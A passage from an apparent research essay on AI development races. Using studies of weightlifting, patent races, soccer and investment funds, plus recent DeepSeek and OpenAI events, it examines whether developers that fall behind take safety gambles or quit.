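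Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model, in which strategies that earn more spread through a population. Of its four strategies, one always plays Safe, one always plays Unsafe, and the other two start with Safe or Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move. When earnings strongly affect which strategies spread, the model favours always playing Unsafe at a 10% maximum, starting Unsafe and then copying at 60%, and starting Safe and then copying at 90%. With more random behaviour, it roughly reproduces how often each group chose Unsafe. But none of the four strategies takes account of who is ahead, so this match supports imitation as an explanation, not fear of falling behind.

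The experiment leaves out several things that matter after sabotage. Every gap came from the players' own choices and could grow by at most half a step per round, so nobody suffered a sudden loss. Players had no running costs to save by leaving. A winner's misfortune hurt only the winner, so players never had to weigh a rival's safe victory against a disaster for both. The regression also models the gap's effect on risk-taking as a straight line, so it couldn't detect risk-taking that rises and then falls as a competitor drops further behind.

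### Where risk-taking peaks

Weightlifting provides better evidence on that point. In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Genakos and Pagliero (2012) studied 3,763 athletes at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. Each athlete has six attempts and must announce the weight before each one. A heavier weight earns a higher score if lifted but is more likely to end in failure, so the announced weight shows how much risk the athlete meant to take, separately from how the lift went.

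Athletes took the most risk in sixth place, announcing weights about 1.8 kg heavier than they would have in first place. That is half the average increase from one attempt to the next. Simpler estimates gave a difference of 0.7 to 0.9 kg, also largest in sixth place. The difference shrank at lower ranks, and athletes below 17th place took about as much risk as leaders.

The researchers compared each athlete's choices at different moments of the same competition, so lasting differences in ability between athletes can't explain the pattern. An athlete's best and worst ranks within a competition were six places apart on average, often because a single lift had succeeded or failed. The study therefore comes closer than the AI race experiment to comparing a competitor before and after a setback.

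The rise and fall in risk-taking matches the earlier example of a race with a fixed end, where a long shot helps most when the gap is moderate. It fits less well with *Hail Mary Pass*, in which the follower takes the risky move at every gap until it quits. Lifters near the bottom of the ranking mostly stayed in the competition and went back to cautious weights. They had little to save by leaving, so we can't tell from the study whether a developer with high running costs would quit at that point.

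An athlete's rank doesn't show how close the nearest competitors are, so Genakos and Pagliero also looked at the scores just above and below each athlete. Athletes added 1.2 kg when the competitor above was close and the one below was far away, and took off 1.2 kg in the opposite case. Athletes in fourth place also took clearly more risk than those in third, the last place that earns a medal. In an AI race with several developers, a laggard with another developer close behind it might therefore respond to a setback by protecting its place, if that place was worth having.

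The extra risk was small. Each additional kilogram lowered the chance of a successful lift by about 1.2 percentage points, so an athlete in sixth place reduced their chance of success by about 2 points. But in the worked example based on Stafford and colleagues' model, a setback could multiply the risk of disaster by six. The difference may come from the choices available, since a lifter can add as little as one kilogram.

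### Evidence that trailing does not always lead to gambling

In *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings*, Nishihata and Otani (2024) studied bench-press competitions in which amateurs compete without prize money. Lifters took more risk, by attempting heavier weights, both when they had a chance to overtake someone and when someone below threatened to overtake them. Attempts to overtake were less likely to succeed, especially on the third and last attempt.

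Lifters who had often met the same rivals responded more strongly to pressure. Nishihata and Otani think this is because familiarity helps lifters handle competition, not because of enmity. Their simulations also suggest that without pressure from rivals, many lifters would choose lighter weights and still fail more often.

People don't always take a long shot when it is their best choice. Lee and Wang (2012), in *Rational Long Shot in Dynamic Tournament with Interim Performance Feedback*, tested a two-person tournament in the laboratory, with simple rules and clear incentives. When their theory predicted the risky tactic, 71% of participants chose it. That rose to 81% when the risky tactic was the better choice whatever the opponent did.

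Nieken and Sliwka (2010), cited by Nishihata and Otani, found that leaders and laggards both adjust their risks depending on whether the two sides' gambles tend to succeed or fail together. This correlation is also central to Cabral's model, where a laggard can't catch up by copying the leader's research path.

Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach (2017), in *Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments*, found no support in professional soccer for any of the three predictions they tested: that winning the first stage makes a team try harder, that leaders sabotage their rivals to protect a lead, and that trailing teams take more risk because they have nothing to lose. An earlier version of the study, *Leading-effect vs. Risk-taking in Dynamic Tournaments* (2013), describes two-game contests in which chance determined which team had an advantage in which game, so differences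 between strong and weak teams are less likely to explain the result. However, Genakos and Pagliero cite a study that found losing soccer teams were more likely to make risky substitutions.

Studies of investment funds disagree too. Genakos and Pagliero cite two that found more volatile returns among funds that had done badly by mid-year. But *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* (2024) cites a 2003 study by Taylor in which leading managers took more risk than trailing ones. This may be because a leader that expects its rivals to gamble can't protect its position by playing safe. Being behind is not enough by itself to predict that a competitor will gamble.

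### Whether laggards quit

In the laboratory, players who fall behind quit less readily than patent-race models predict. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) had 94 people play 470 races based on the model of Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues. In each round, players chose an effort of 0, 1 or 2, at a cost of 0, 0.2 or 0.8. The first to collect 16 points won a prize of 20. If both made an effort, each gained an extra point, which represents learning from a rival's research. This version, like the original model, predicts that a player two or more points behind will quit at once.

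| Position at the start of the round | Average effort, long races | Average effort, short races |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Ahead | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Behind | 0.84 | 0.96 |

As the theory predicts, players who were level made the most effort and those who were behind made the least. Yet followers kept spending even though players who started ahead won about 95% of the time. Some of this effort was reasonable, because a follower only one point behind should sometimes try to catch up. But in every race with an unequal start, the follower began two or four points behind and should have quit immediately.

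Players did learn to give up with experience. In sessions that began with the short races, followers' average effort fell from 0.97 in the first half to 0.59 in the second. In sessions that began with the long races, it fell from 1.10 to 0.95. An AI developer may go through a decisive race only once, so the behaviour of beginners is probably the better guide, and a lagging developer may drop out later than the models predict. But a company spending billions has more reason to calculate carefully than a participant with a few dollars at stake, and its investors may force it to stop.

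An earlier experiment by Zizzo (2002) tested the model of Harris and Vickers. Leaders invested no more than followers who weren't far behind, and the race didn't turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. These results cast doubt on the prediction that a small setback will slow a laggard.

Among the experiments Kassab and Xie describe, Aghion and colleagues (2018) found that stronger competition led firms that were level to invest more and laggards to invest less. In Silipo's (2005) experiment, players were more likely to cooperate if they started level, but stopped as they neared the finish. Silipo's result suggests that a setback to one of two developers that had agreed to slow down could put the agreement at risk even without a threat of sabotage, since the experiment involved none.

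In the third experiment, Breitmoser and colleagues (2010) tested several models of races that never end, including Hörner's. Participants responded less to changes in conditions than the equilibria predicted. Their behaviour was closer to a theory in which players make mistakes, but less often when the mistake would lose them more.

The thresholds in the earlier calculations should be read differently if developers sometimes make mistakes. This example uses the payoffs from the first calculation, where exit is worth 0, and assumes that the chance of each choice is proportional to exp(20 × its value). The number 20 is arbitrary, and a higher one would mean fewer mistakes.

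| | Wait | Gamble | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the setback | 53% | 47% | Under 1% |
| After a moderate setback | 6% | 93% | 1% |
| After a severe setback | 34% | 30% | 36% |

We can still confidently predict a gamble after a moderate setback, because gambling is worth much more to the developer than the alternatives. After a severe setback, all three choices are worth almost the same, so exit is only slightly more likely than the others. A forecast should therefore give both the best choice and how much more it is worth than the next best.

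### AI developers that fell behind

Recent events at AI companies offer some evidence about speed but very little about safety. American restrictions on advanced chips have limited the computing power available to Chinese developers. One of these developers, DeepSeek, released its V3 model in December 2024. It trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a chip that Nvidia made with slower links to other chips to comply with the restrictions. DeepSeek also designed the model and its training methods to need less computing power.

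A shortage of chips reduces a developer's speed but leaves its current position unchanged, and this kind of setback favours a hasty plan. Getting more out of the available chips looks more like continuing with the existing plan. But a company that keeps up its pace with fewer chips might be doing so partly by testing its models less, which would be a gamble.

OpenAI fell behind because a rival improved, not because it lost anything it had. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 had beaten OpenAI's models on many tests, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. According to press reports, he told them to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and postponed other projects, including advertising. This fits Hörner's model, in which a close follower works harder to regain the lead. OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2, less than two weeks later. Most of the work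 on it must have come before the memo, so the short interval doesn't show that OpenAI rushed its safety tests.

Postponing an advertising project changes a company's priorities without reducing its precautions. To find out whether either company gambled, one would have to compare how long testers had each model, how much staff time and computing power went into safety, and which known faults the company accepted at release, both before and after the setback. The evidence on the historical arms races discussed earlier also lacks this kind of comparison.

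Neither case was sabotage, and both companies had other reasons to act as they did. OpenAI had customers to keep even if it didn't care about reaching a decisive system first, and DeepSeek would have saved money by using its chips efficiently even without the restrictions. Unlike a rival's product launch, chip controls resemble sabotage in that a foreign government imposes them deliberately, so they could make a developer more hostile as well as slow its work.
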